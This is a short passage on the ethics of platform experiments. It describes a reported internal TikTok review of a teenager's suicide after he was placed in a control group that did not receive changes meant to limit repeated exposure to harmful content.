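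An experiment can also put people at risk by withholding a change from them. According to Martin, Bloomberg reported on an internal TikTok review of the case of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. TikTok had placed him in a control group of about 10% of its users, who did not get changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Nobody can know whether the changes would have made a difference in his case. TikTok had announced a billion monthly users in 2021, so the control group may have included about 100 million people, far more than needed to detect a difference in even a rare outcome.
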